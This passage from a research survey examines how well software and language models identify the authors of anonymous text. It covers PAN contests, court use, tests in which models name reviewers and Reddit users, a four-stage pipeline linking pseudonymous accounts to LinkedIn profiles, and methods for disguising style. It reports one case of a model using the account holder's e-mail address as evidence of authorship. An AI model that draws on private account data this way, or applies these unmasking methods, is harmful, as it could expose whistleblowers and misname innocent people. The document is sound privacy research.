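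The 2023 contest added speech, so a program might have to match someone's essay to an interview. Eleven teams entered, and many of their programs did about as well as random guessing. The winner scored 0.888 overall on essays paired with e-mails and between 0.535 and 0.619 on the other five combinations. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023) attributes the higher score to the training data. The winning team had added the 2022 training data to its own, and that data included the essay and e-mail pairs used in the test, so its program had been trained on the answers. PAN's 2026 programme has no task on whether two texts share an author.

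### Journalists and their tweets

A cleaner test of genre needs the same people writing in two genres, and enough of them to train a program. Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *CROSSNEWS*, from journalists' articles and tweets. They matched 500 reporters at the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India* to their Twitter accounts by hand, and collected 100 articles and 100 tweets from each. For training, they linked about 2,260 other journalists to their accounts automatically, and they estimate that 94% of those links are correct.

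The table gives the share of pairs that three methods judged correctly. Random guessing would get 50%. The first method uses character, word and grammar sequences, and LUAR is the style embedding from the previous section. Both were trained on pairs of the same kind as the test pairs. Ma and colleagues introduced SELMA, which takes a language model that turns texts into lists of numbers and instructs it to focus on style, with no further training.

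| Method | Two articles | Two tweets | An article and a tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character, word and grammar sequences | 69.5% | 69.4% | 55.8% |
| LUAR | 73.7% | 72.9% | 67.8% |
| SELMA | 85.8% | 66.1% | 78.5% |

The top row separates the effect of genre from the effect of length better than PAN's results do. The program that counts sequences did equally well on two articles and on two tweets, so short length alone did not make it fail. Its performance fell close to chance only when it had to compare an article with a tweet, and LUAR's performance fell much less in that comparison.

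SELMA's 78.5% is the most encouraging figure for linking accounts across platforms. But if SELMA were tracking writing style, two tweets should have been easier to compare than a tweet and an article, and they were harder. Topic may explain some of this. About 98% of the journalists wrote mainly on one subject, and an article contains enough text to show whether its author covers cricket or the economy. A program could then match a cricket report to a cricket tweet using little information about how either author writes.

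### What makes a score too high

In *Authorship Attribution*, a law journal article, Koppel, Schler and Argamon describe the simplest attribution problem, which is also the most studied. One of a few candidates is certainly the author, the analyst has plenty of writing by each, and the anonymous text is reasonably long. These conditions all make attribution more accurate, but an investigator with one threatening e-mail may have none of them.

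The number of candidates has the most obvious effect on accuracy. Earlier researchers reported over 90% with 50 candidates, while Narayanan and colleagues got 20% with 100,000. But accuracy can be low even with few candidates. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) reports that a standard program identified the author of undisguised essays of about 580 words only 37% of the time among ten candidates, although it had about 7,000 words of earlier writing from each. On an older collection of other people's writing, the same kind of program was right 82% of the time among 40. The gap has more than one possible cause. One likely cause is that the older collection was made up of passages that each person had uploaded together, which can share a subject or even a document, while the essays were new pieces written for the experiment.

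The amount of text can matter even more than the number of candidates. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an experiment on Reddit users in which a program had the right author among its first eight guesses 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% of the time when given 16. A single accuracy figure for "Reddit comments" would therefore be of little use. An account also gets easier to identify as its owner posts more, even if no single post gives the owner away.

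Programs get inflated scores when each author writes repeatedly about the same subjects. Ma and colleagues note that the best programs score 98% on a popular collection of film reviews by 62 people, and that identifying the topic and counting character sequences work well on collections like it. Most collections are in English and cover one kind of text, so a program can appear to recognise authors when it is recognising subjects. *The Million Authors Corpus*, which collects Wikipedia contributions in dozens of languages, was built to address this problem.

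In every one of Narayanan and colleagues' trials, the right blog was among the 100,000 candidates, a condition that is easy to overlook. If only half of all anonymous posts came from bloggers in the collection, the first guess could be right at most 10% of the time, because every guess about the other half would be wrong. Letting the program decline to answer helps only if it is less confident when the author is missing, and a test in which the author is always present can't show whether it is.

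### Searching for a few guilty accounts

Even a fair test score can mislead an investigator who uses the program to search a large group. Suppose fraudsters run 10 of a forum's 10,000 accounts, and a program compares every account's posts with messages the fraudsters are known to have written. It correctly flags 95% of the fraudsters' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, which is better than any result in the PAN contests on mixed genres. On average, it flags 9.5 of the fraudsters' accounts and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to fraudsters.

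If the false positive rate were 0.01% and the catch rate stayed the same, the program would flag about one innocent account, and about 90% of the flagged accounts would be guilty. Many studies don't report their false positive rate, and few could measure one this low. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if a program makes no errors in *n* trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. PAN's 2020 test had 6,900 pairs by different authors, so even a program that got all of them right could have had a false positive rate of 0.04%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 such pairs with no mistakes, and the pairs would have to resemble posts from the forum.

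The same arithmetic explains a puzzling result from September 2026. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 systems on texts in ten languages, from tweets to poetry, without training any of them for the task. The best system at verification had an AUC-ROC of 0.968. At the threshold where its two kinds of error were equally common, it misjudged 7.6% of both matching and non-matching pairs. Yet when it had to search 21,808 texts for one by the same author, it placed a correct text among its first five only 24.7% of the time. The best system at searching managed 25.8%. With an error rate of 7.6%, about 1,650 wrong texts would pass the threshold in each search, far outnumbering the one or two right ones.

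The verification score probably overstates performance too. Huang and colleagues counted every non-matching pair in a collection that mixes languages and genres, so a program can separate some pairs, such as a Korean news report and a French poem, without analyzing style. The search results also varied a good deal by language, with a best figure of 42.5% for Chinese and 19.0% for Russian. On Arabic, a simple count of shared character sequences narrowly beat every neural network in the by-language comparison.

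A search can still be useful. In the forum example, the weaker program cuts 10,000 accounts to about 109 and loses hardly any of the guilty ones. This greatly helps an investigator who can check payment records for 109 people but not for 10,000. The harm comes from treating everyone on the list as guilty.

### Evidence in court

In court cases, the police usually already have a suspect, and forensic linguists report a likelihood ratio, which leads to the same answer as the head count above. In the forum example, the program is 95 times as likely to flag a guilty account as an innocent one (95% divided by 1%). The starting odds of guilt are 10 to 9,990, so a flag raises them to 950 to 9,990, a probability of about 9%. Now suppose that a company memo has leaked, that only ten employees had access to it, and that the same program flags one of them. If nothing else distinguishes the ten, the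 starting odds are 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 95 to 9, or about 91%. The probability is much higher because the access list leaves only ten suspects.

A lawyer could easily misstate "the program wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people" as "there is a 99% chance that this man is guilty". In the forum example, the second statement is off by a factor of eleven. The risk is greatest when the police found the suspect through the stylistic search, because a jury might then think the match confirms other evidence when there is none.

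The safest use of stylistic evidence has been as a lead. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) lists the Unabomber investigation among the criminal cases that authorship analysis helped to resolve. FBI agents compared the bomber's published manifesto with letters provided by Ted Kaczynski's family and used the similarities to help obtain a warrant. They found a bomb and a draft of the manifesto in his cabin, so the case no longer depended on stylistic evidence.

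American courts have been more cautious about letting an expert name an author. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey allowed an FBI agent to point out similarities between disputed documents and the defendant's known writing, but not to tell the jury who wrote the disputed documents. Federal judges decide such questions under the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, considering factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is.

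A stylometry error rate applies only to the kind of comparison it was measured on. The PAN programs of 2021 had a low error rate on long stories, but an expert who quoted that rate in a case about text messages would badly mislead the court. When PAN's organisers tested programs on comparing essays with text messages in 2022, the best one had an AUC-ROC of 0.568, where 0.5 is chance.

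## How often can a language model name the person who wrote a text?

The programs described so far compare a questioned text with writing by known people. A language model may not need to, because its training data already includes much of what people have published online, often next to the author's name or username. In late 2026, Desai and colleagues tested how often models could name a writer without such a comparison. The best model often named people who had published a lot but almost never those who had published little.

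### One text and nothing else

Each model received only the text, with no web access, list of candidate authors or writing samples. It replied with a name (or a username, for Reddit comments), its reasons, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

A model could pass this test if it had memorised the text along with its author's name. To avoid this, the researchers collected 18,677 texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen with an author's name attached. The largest group was 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote which one. Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors and a former programme chair of the conference, was the only one who handled these reviews, with approval from his university's ethics board. Six researchers also contributed 398 of their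 own anonymous reviews.

The remaining texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in the test. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model, came out in November, after the researchers had finished collecting texts, but its knowledge cutoff was in June. The private reviews are still the cleaner test of Fable 5.2, because nobody could have trained a model on them.

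The researchers removed names, bylines and links to personal pages, but left in passages where reviewers cited their own papers. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the author's name or, for a research paper, the name of any co-author. For the ICML reviews, they also accepted initials and missing middle names. Without these allowances, Fable 5.2's score on those reviews falls from 55% to 50%.

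In one early run, a model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, attributed a text to the person whose account it was using and cited that person's e-mail address as evidence. To avoid this, the researchers then ran nearly all the tests through interfaces that pass no account information to the model.

### Results by kind of text

The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person.

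| Kind of text | Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| New stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
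| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| New signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |

A fifth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, scored between 2% and 8%. Random guessing would score almost 0%, since the author could be anyone. Narayanan and colleagues' program was right 20% of the time on blogs, but it had earlier posts by every candidate.

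ICML published the names of 3,672 of its reviewers. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 this list along with each of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy at naming the reviewer rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so it included the right person for only 84% of the reviews, and the model named that person in about nine out of ten of those cases. People who want to know who rejected their paper can download the same kind of list.

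Scores on the journal reviews are low partly because reviewers had used AI to write many of them. The detector Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as machine-written, and the five models correctly named the reviewer for only 1 to 4% of those. On the rest, Fable 5.2 was right 39% of the time. On reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals, which tend to ask prominent scientists to review, it was right 78% of the time.

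The 31% figure is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole, because the researchers picked 32 communities likely to have long posts and kept only comments with at least 200 words of the author's own text. Accuracy also varied a lot between communities. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++ and 13% in one on anthropology. The model identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. This is lower than the share of comments it identified because the most active people write more comments and are easier to recognise.

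### Why well-known writers are easier to name

On Reddit, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose steadily with how much the user had posted in the same community in the twelve months ending in May 2026.

| Posts and comments in the community | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 named the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

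The pattern was the same for fiction. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of the stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. It named the author of half the stories by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000.

Models probably learn to name authors during training, which consists largely of predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. In a forum thread the username comes just before the comment, so a model predicts the comment better if it has linked that username to certain subjects, opinions and turns of phrase. The model can later use those links to identify the username behind an unsigned comment. Nobody outside the companies can check this directly, because the companies don't publish their training data.

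As a stand-in, Desai and colleagues therefore gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. These ratings predicted well whether a model could identify the person's writing. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC-ROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the amount of recent posting.

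Two results suggest that the rating doesn't just pick out famous people who are easier to identify for some other reason, such as a more distinctive style. Among Reddit accounts with similar amounts of posting, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated familiar and at most 14% of the others. It can also imitate some of the users it recognises when given only the username and the name of the community, which suggests that it has stored something about how they write. One model's rating also predicts another model's success. Opus 5.5 named 35% of the journal reviewers whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as known and 4.5% of the others, presumably because both companies trained on much the same web pages.

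Longer reasoning helps a model name writers who are only slightly familiar to it. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 at several reasoning settings on 442 comments by 216 Reddit users. For very familiar users, it was right about nine times in ten at every setting. For users it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest, with most of the gain toward the top of the range. For unfamiliar users, accuracy was 0% until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. The researchers ran the main tests of Fable 5.2 one step below its highest setting, so the main-test figures above probably understate its accuracy on slightly familiar writers.

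### Confidence, length and repetition

A wrong name can harm an innocent person, so it matters whether a model is more confident when it is right. Fable 5.2 is, though its stated confidence tends to be too low. On the texts from public sources, it was right 27% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 17%. It gave a confidence of 25% or more on a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right. For every 100 texts, those answers included about 22 of the 27 right names it gave, along with about 3 wrong ones. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with a confidence of 80% or higher.

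Other models' confidence is less reliable. Gemini 4 Argon named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 3.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's confidence averaged 43% and its accuracy was 5%, so a user can learn almost nothing from its confidence.

Desai and colleagues conclude that someone who relied on the strongest model's confident answers would almost always be right. This holds for their mixture of texts, in which the model knew a good share of the writers. Suppose someone ran the model on 10,000 anonymous complaints, nearly all by people who have published nothing. If it still gave fairly confident wrong names for 3 texts in every 100, it would produce about 300 false names and hardly any correct ones. The paper does not report how often the model is confidently wrong about unknown writers, which is the number such a user would need.

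Fable 5.2 identified writers more often from longer texts. It named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though there were only about 30 stories in each group. Well-known authors may also be more likely to publish long pieces, so fame could explain part of the difference. Among the six researchers' own reviews, the model named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter meta-reviews, which sum up other people's reviews. Just two of the six had written all the meta-reviews, so this difference may also partly reflect who wrote them.

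Asking a model the same questions again changes its overall accuracy little. In five runs over the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right every time on 25% of the comments and wrong every time on 63%. Its right answers usually stayed the same from run to run, but its wrong answers tended to change.

### What the text gives away

Stylometry tries to ignore what a text is about. These models are free to use everything, and much of what they use is content.

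The most obvious clue to a reviewer's identity is a citation of their own work. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 contained one. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those and in 17% of the others. Self-citation makes a reviewer much easier to identify, but most of the reviewers the model correctly named had not cited themselves.

Topic is a subtler clue, since a model might name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the problem. The researchers tested this with Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers that Pangram had labelled human. They gave it five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two people who work on that topic, and one of them was a co-author in 12% of cases. The figure was 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% when the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it. The rise from 53% to 76% can't be attributed to style alone, because a full paper also contains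 more content, including which earlier studies the authors discuss and how they set up their experiments.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) had models choose the likely author of a paper from five experts in the field, based on its title and abstract. The models did this better than people, even when the test excluded stylistic clues and references. Gloire and Mitra attribute this to fairly stable habits in how researchers frame problems and what they choose to work on. Choosing among five candidates is far easier than naming an author without a list, but it is close to what a curious author faces in a small field.

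A paper's topic is less useful for identifying who reviewed it than who wrote it, because dozens of people might be qualified to review it. Opus 5.5 correctly named only 2% of journal reviewers from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% from the review itself.

The models' explanations cite both content and style. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of a signed review for *Nature Sustainability*, with 27% confidence. It pointed to the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and to a specialist reading of the Easterlin paradox (the finding that long-run economic growth does not seem to make countries happier). The only stylistic evidence it cited was British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. For "Lost Child", a new story in *The New Yorker*, it named Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing sentences that drop their subjects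 and begin with "For", together with the story's menacing subject matter.

Such explanations are only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, because it can give a plausible reason for a name it arrived at some other way. The researchers used Gemini with Google search to check the facts in the explanations, and found support for 96% of 5,414 checkable claims by four of the models. In their tests, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned references to earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the layout of a review, which hardly differs between reviewers.

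### How often the models refuse

Every model declined fewer than 2% of the requests sent through the companies' programming interfaces, and the two Claude models refused most often. Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface, and on 323 of the same comments through Claude Code. The reason it gave most often for refusing was the harm of naming the wrong person.

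The gap suggests that refusal depends a good deal on the product around a model, and that the companies could therefore make refusals more common. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

### Adding measurements to the model's judgement

A model can't name a writer it has never encountered unless someone supplies samples of the writer's work. With those samples, it does the same job as the older programs.

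Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tried this on English-language news articles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025). They had noticed that when the model compared the styles of two news articles just by reading them, it kept concluding that the styles were very different, even when both articles were in the same formal register. In their method, SALA, a program therefore first computes figures such as average sentence length, the number of distinct words and the amount of punctuation, while the model describes the tone and general style. The model then uses all of this to judge how likely it is that two articles share an author.

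In the easier test, the model had to say whether a particular journalist had written an article, and half of the articles were by that journalist. SALA's F1 was 0.827 when it had 500 earlier articles by the journalist and 0.674 when it had ten. The unaided model's F1 was 0.681 with 500 articles. Adding more articles stopped helping much at around 300, which is more than most people have published. When the model had to tell ten journalists apart, SALA's F1 fell to 0.363.

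In the harder test, the model got an article and no suspect. When it had to find candidates by searching the web, it never named the right author, mainly because the true author was among its 20 candidates only 1.2% of the time. When Zhang and Zhang gave it a database of journalists and their articles, the true author was among the 20 in 78% of cases. But the model ranked the true author first only 7.8% of the time, and in the top three only 15.6% of the time. When the true author was on the shortlist, the model's first choice was right 12.5% of the time, against 5% for a random pick from 20. So the model mainly struggled to recognise the journalist's style, and a better search would not have helped much.

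These figures are far below those of Desai and colleagues, but they don't show that measurements are useless, because the model is much older and newspaper editors reduce the differences between writers. Nobody has yet published a test of SALA's approach with a model as strong as Fable 5.2.

### Matching a pseudonym to a profile

Unlike SALA, the method in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on what people say about themselves. It looks for the same person in two collections of profiles and has four stages.

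- **Extract.** A model reads everything an account has posted and summarises what it reveals about its owner. Over several years someone might mention moving from Lisbon to Leeds, working on hospital software and keeping bees.
- **Search.** A neural network turns each summary into a list of numbers, as a style embedding does, but here similar lists mean similar content. The program retrieves the profiles closest to the one in question.
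- **Reason.** A model compares the leading candidates in detail and either picks one or declines. Software jobs are common, but few people who have them also moved from Lisbon to Leeds and keep bees.
- **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, and the program reports only those above a threshold.

In the main test, researchers took the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and tried to find their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They knew the correct matches because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their Hacker News pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. The table gives recall, here the share of the 987 people whom the method matched correctly, at two levels of precision.

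| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, matching lists of attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method adapts one that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It works well on structured data such as ratings but barely works on facts scattered through years of conversation. The reasoning stage helps most when mistakes must be rare.

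The recall figure at 99% precision could easily change, because it is based on about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones, and a few more errors would shift it considerably. In a separate experiment that varied the number of candidates, using the same 89,000 accounts, recall at 99% precision was 33%. Recall at 90% precision was more stable, falling only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

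Two further tests split Reddit users' histories in half and tried to match the halves. The first used only opinions about films, with one half from the largest film forum and the other from smaller ones. The method matched 8.5% of 9,781 users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The second test compared 5,000 users' older comments with ones written at least a year later, among 10,000 candidates. The method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

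Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent web access and a description of one person at a time. It correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged 9 of the names correct, though they had no answer key to check them against.

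### How far these matches carry over

The main weakness of these tests, which Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could only use people whose identity they could confirm. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is probably not trying to hide. The two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than a person's public account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues expect recall to be lower for careful people.

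They argue that the rate of wrong matches should still carry over, since they see no reason for a well-calibrated method to make more wrong guesses about the average profile. This seems reasonable, but a steady rate of wrong matches protects people less than it appears to, because wrong names make up a larger share of the results when the method finds fewer people. If the method finds 450 of 1,000 people and names 5 others wrongly, its precision is 99%. If those 1,000 people were more careful and it found only 45, the same 5 mistakes would lower its precision to 90%.

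Matching is harder when most of the people in a search have no second profile to find. The researchers estimate that even if only one in 10,000 people were findable, a simpler version of their method would still match at least 9% of those people at 90% precision. They based that estimate on 5,000 test profiles with no true match. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a threshold that produced no false matches in that test could still produce them up to 0.06% of the time. In a search of 10,000 people with one real match, that could mean up to six false names, with a 9% chance of finding the true one. The researchers say their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

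They are also pessimistic about refusals as a safeguard. People ask language models to summarise posts, search profiles and rank candidates for ordinary reasons, so no single request looks suspicious.

### Little-known writers

For the 71 stories by authors without a Goodreads profile, Fable 5.2 named three authors and Opus 5.5 named none. Fable 5.2 also named the writer of one of the 47 comments by Reddit users with no recent activity in the community. For now, a model that works from memory is therefore fairly unlikely to name someone who has published almost nothing. But Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named nearly twice as many Reddit users.

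But these tests cover only cases where the model has nothing to compare the text with. An employer who has an anonymous complaint and e-mails from each employee can compare them, so the model doesn't need to have learned about the employees in training. This is ordinary closed-set or open-set attribution, in which an unknown person is as easy to identify as a famous one. Lermen and colleagues' method doesn't depend on fame either, because it needs only a second profile, such as a LinkedIn page, which an unknown person may well have.

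There is also little evidence about the kinds of writing that ordinary people most want to keep anonymous. Desai and colleagues tested writing by academics, fiction writers and people who leave long comments on forums, but not workplace complaints, letters or private messages. A model may be unable to match a person's formal complaint to their forum comments. Older programs became much less accurate when the genre changed. The models still worked when the genre changed from research papers to reviews, but a researcher's papers and reviews share a subject and a vocabulary.

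An unknown writer's text can also cause trouble for someone else, because the model may name the wrong person. The researchers asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure, and Fable 5.2 named someone for 93% of the texts. A model can offer only names it has learned, so when it doesn't know the real author, it will probably name a better-known person who writes about the same subjects. For example, if a junior nurse posts anonymously about a hospital, the model may name a doctor who has publicly criticised that hospital for years.

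## How well did people and early software hide an author's style?

The accuracy figures so far come from people who weren't trying to disguise their writing. Before language models could reword text, a writer who wanted to hide could either write differently or run the text through software. In experiments, untrained people hid their style fairly well when they wrote something new. Software that altered an existing text usually either left its author recognisable or damaged its meaning.

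In an early study, Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006) found that for the *Federalist* essays, about 14 changes per thousand words were enough to make a program attribute Madison's writing to Hamilton. However, they changed only the numbers that the program computed from the essays, so they never had to write sentences that matched the new numbers and still made sense.

### Volunteers who changed their own style

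Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) ran the first large test with real writing, in *Adversarial Stylometry*. They started with 12 people they knew or recruited through classes at Drexel University, then hired 45 more through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the 45 supplied at least 6,500 words of their own formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood as if for a college application while trying to hide their style, with no instructions on how to hide it. For the other, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their own day in his style. The work took about an hour and paid three to five dollars.

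The researchers trained three programs on the older writing and used them to identify the author of each new piece from lists of 5 to 40 candidates. One program used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length. Another gave extra weight to words with many synonyms, because choosing one of them reveals more about the writer. The strongest used 557 features, 403 of which were rates of function words. On older passages held back from training, it picked the right author from 40 candidates about 80% of the time.

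When people hid their style, two of the programs did no better than guessing, and the strongest did only slightly better. Imitations also lowered accuracy to about chance or below. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, although the strongest program did so only about half as often as the others.

Many participants later said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and their disguised texts did have shorter sentences and simpler words than their normal writing. Brennan and colleagues also noticed that the programs often attributed disguised texts to the same few participants, regardless of who wrote them. An employee who disguises a complaint may therefore direct suspicion at a colleague.

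The experiment did not test whether people lose some of their meaning when they hide their style. The participants wrote something new on an easy subject, so they could leave out anything that was hard to put simply. An engineer reporting a reactor fault has less freedom to do that. Brennan and colleagues suggest that disguise might work less well in narrow kinds of writing, such as scientific papers, where there are fewer ways to make a point.

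### A control group

Wang and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier figure of 37% accuracy with ten candidates, checked these results in two ways. They first rebuilt the strongest program and repeated the analysis on the original texts. The rebuilt program was almost exactly as accurate as the original program on undisguised passages. Its accuracy fell sharply on disguised ones, and imitation again lowered it more than hiding did.

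The original design had a flaw that repeating the analysis couldn't fix. Nobody had written the new pieces in their usual style, so the programs might have done badly on them just because the topics were new.

For the second check, Wang and colleagues recruited 65 new people in 2019 and randomly assigned them to three groups. All of them described their neighbourhood. One group received no instruction about style, one had to hide their style, and one had to imitate McCarthy. The researchers also machine-translated the first group's essays into another language and back. The table shows how often the strongest program named the right author.

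| Essay | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 48.9% | 36.6% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Writer hid own style | 29.4% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Writer imitated McCarthy | 34.5% | 21.5% | 19.4% | – |
| Translated through Japanese | 34.8% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Translated through German | 38.9% | 26.5% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Translated through German, then Japanese | 39.7% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 23.6% |
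| Random guess | 20.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

The original study's main claim held up. Untrained amateurs could hide their authorship from a standard program, and those who hid their own style reduced its accuracy to about chance. But disguise had a smaller effect than the study suggested. Much of the drop from around 80% accuracy to chance probably came from the change of subject, since the program was already wrong about most of the undisguised essays.

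Hiding also worked better than imitating this time, the reverse of the earlier result. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have differed in skill, or that it is easier to sound like McCarthy when narrating your day in the third person than when describing your neighbourhood to a college.

The researchers report that every reduction in the table is statistically significant, with odds of less than one in a thousand that it arose by chance. Their tests overstate this certainty because they drew 1,000 random lists of candidates from the same few dozen people and treated each list as a separate observation. With 20 candidates from a control group of 21, nearly every list contains the same people, so the results hardly vary and even small differences look highly significant. Counting writers is more informative. With 20 candidates, the program recognised about six of the 21 people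 who used no disguise and about one of the 27 who hid their style, a gap that is still unlikely to be luck. But if the 17 imitators had written normally, the program would probably have recognised only two or three more of them, a difference that could easily be luck.

### Round-trip translation

In round-trip translation, a program translates a text into another language and back, in the hope of changing the wording but keeping the meaning. The writer needs no skill and doesn't have to know which habits to change.

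Brennan and colleagues tested machine translation on writing from their 12 original participants and concluded that it did not protect people from being identified. The synonym program identified the correct author 84.5% of the time on the original texts, 84.8% after Google Translate had translated them into Japanese and back, and 75% after translation through German and then Japanese. That program ignores the 319 most common words and matches texts by the rarer words they share, many of which tend to survive translation. The other two programs' accuracy fell from about 65% to between 44% and 59% after translation through one language.

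The translations were also poor. Translation through German and Japanese and back to English turned McCarthy's "the things you put into your head are there forever" into "You are dead, that there always is set". Simple sentences kept their meaning, but often changed too little to hide the author's style.

Google replaced its translation system with a neural network in 2016, and by the time of the replication, round-trip translation looked better at hiding authors. Translating through Japanese reduced attribution accuracy with ten candidates from 37% to 24%, about as much as imitating McCarthy did. Translating through German and then Japanese hid authors less well than Japanese alone and distorted the meaning more. One translated sentence omitted the grocery store that was five minutes' walk from the writer's house.

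Wang and colleagues read the translations and found that they rarely changed the meaning much. The system handled misspellings badly, turning "footbal" into "foot bales" and copying "optomistic" unchanged, which could give away anyone who habitually spells it that way. They also warn that using an online translator can expose a whistleblower more directly than writing style does, because an employer who monitors the network may see the connection.

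Almishari and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to reword existing texts. The results kept the meaning better than round-trip translation and were also harder to attribute. The neighbourhood essays are weaker evidence that human rewriting can preserve meaning. However, rewriting by hand is slow, and a person with a secret has to show the text to a stranger.

### PAN's author masking tasks

Between 2016 and 2018, PAN ran a contest for programs that disguise a text automatically, which it called author masking. Each problem consisted of a text and one or more other texts by the same person. The program had to reword the first text so that verification programs would no longer conclude that the author was the same. PAN judged the results by three criteria:

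- **Safe:** a forensic analysis doesn't reveal the original author.
- **Sound:** the new text follows from the old one in meaning.
- **Sensible:** the new text reads well enough not to attract attention.

A program can easily meet some of these criteria and fail the others. For example, if it returns the text unchanged, the result is sound and sensible but not safe.

The organisers tested each obfuscator against 44 verifiers from PAN's contests of 2013 to 2015. In the first two years, they gave an obfuscator credit for the share of each verifier's correct "same author" answers that it reversed. Under this rule, reversing one of the only two correct answers by a hopeless verifier earned as much as reversing half the correct answers by the best one. Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, replaced it with a points system:

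points for a reversed answer = effectiveness × coverage × unambiguity

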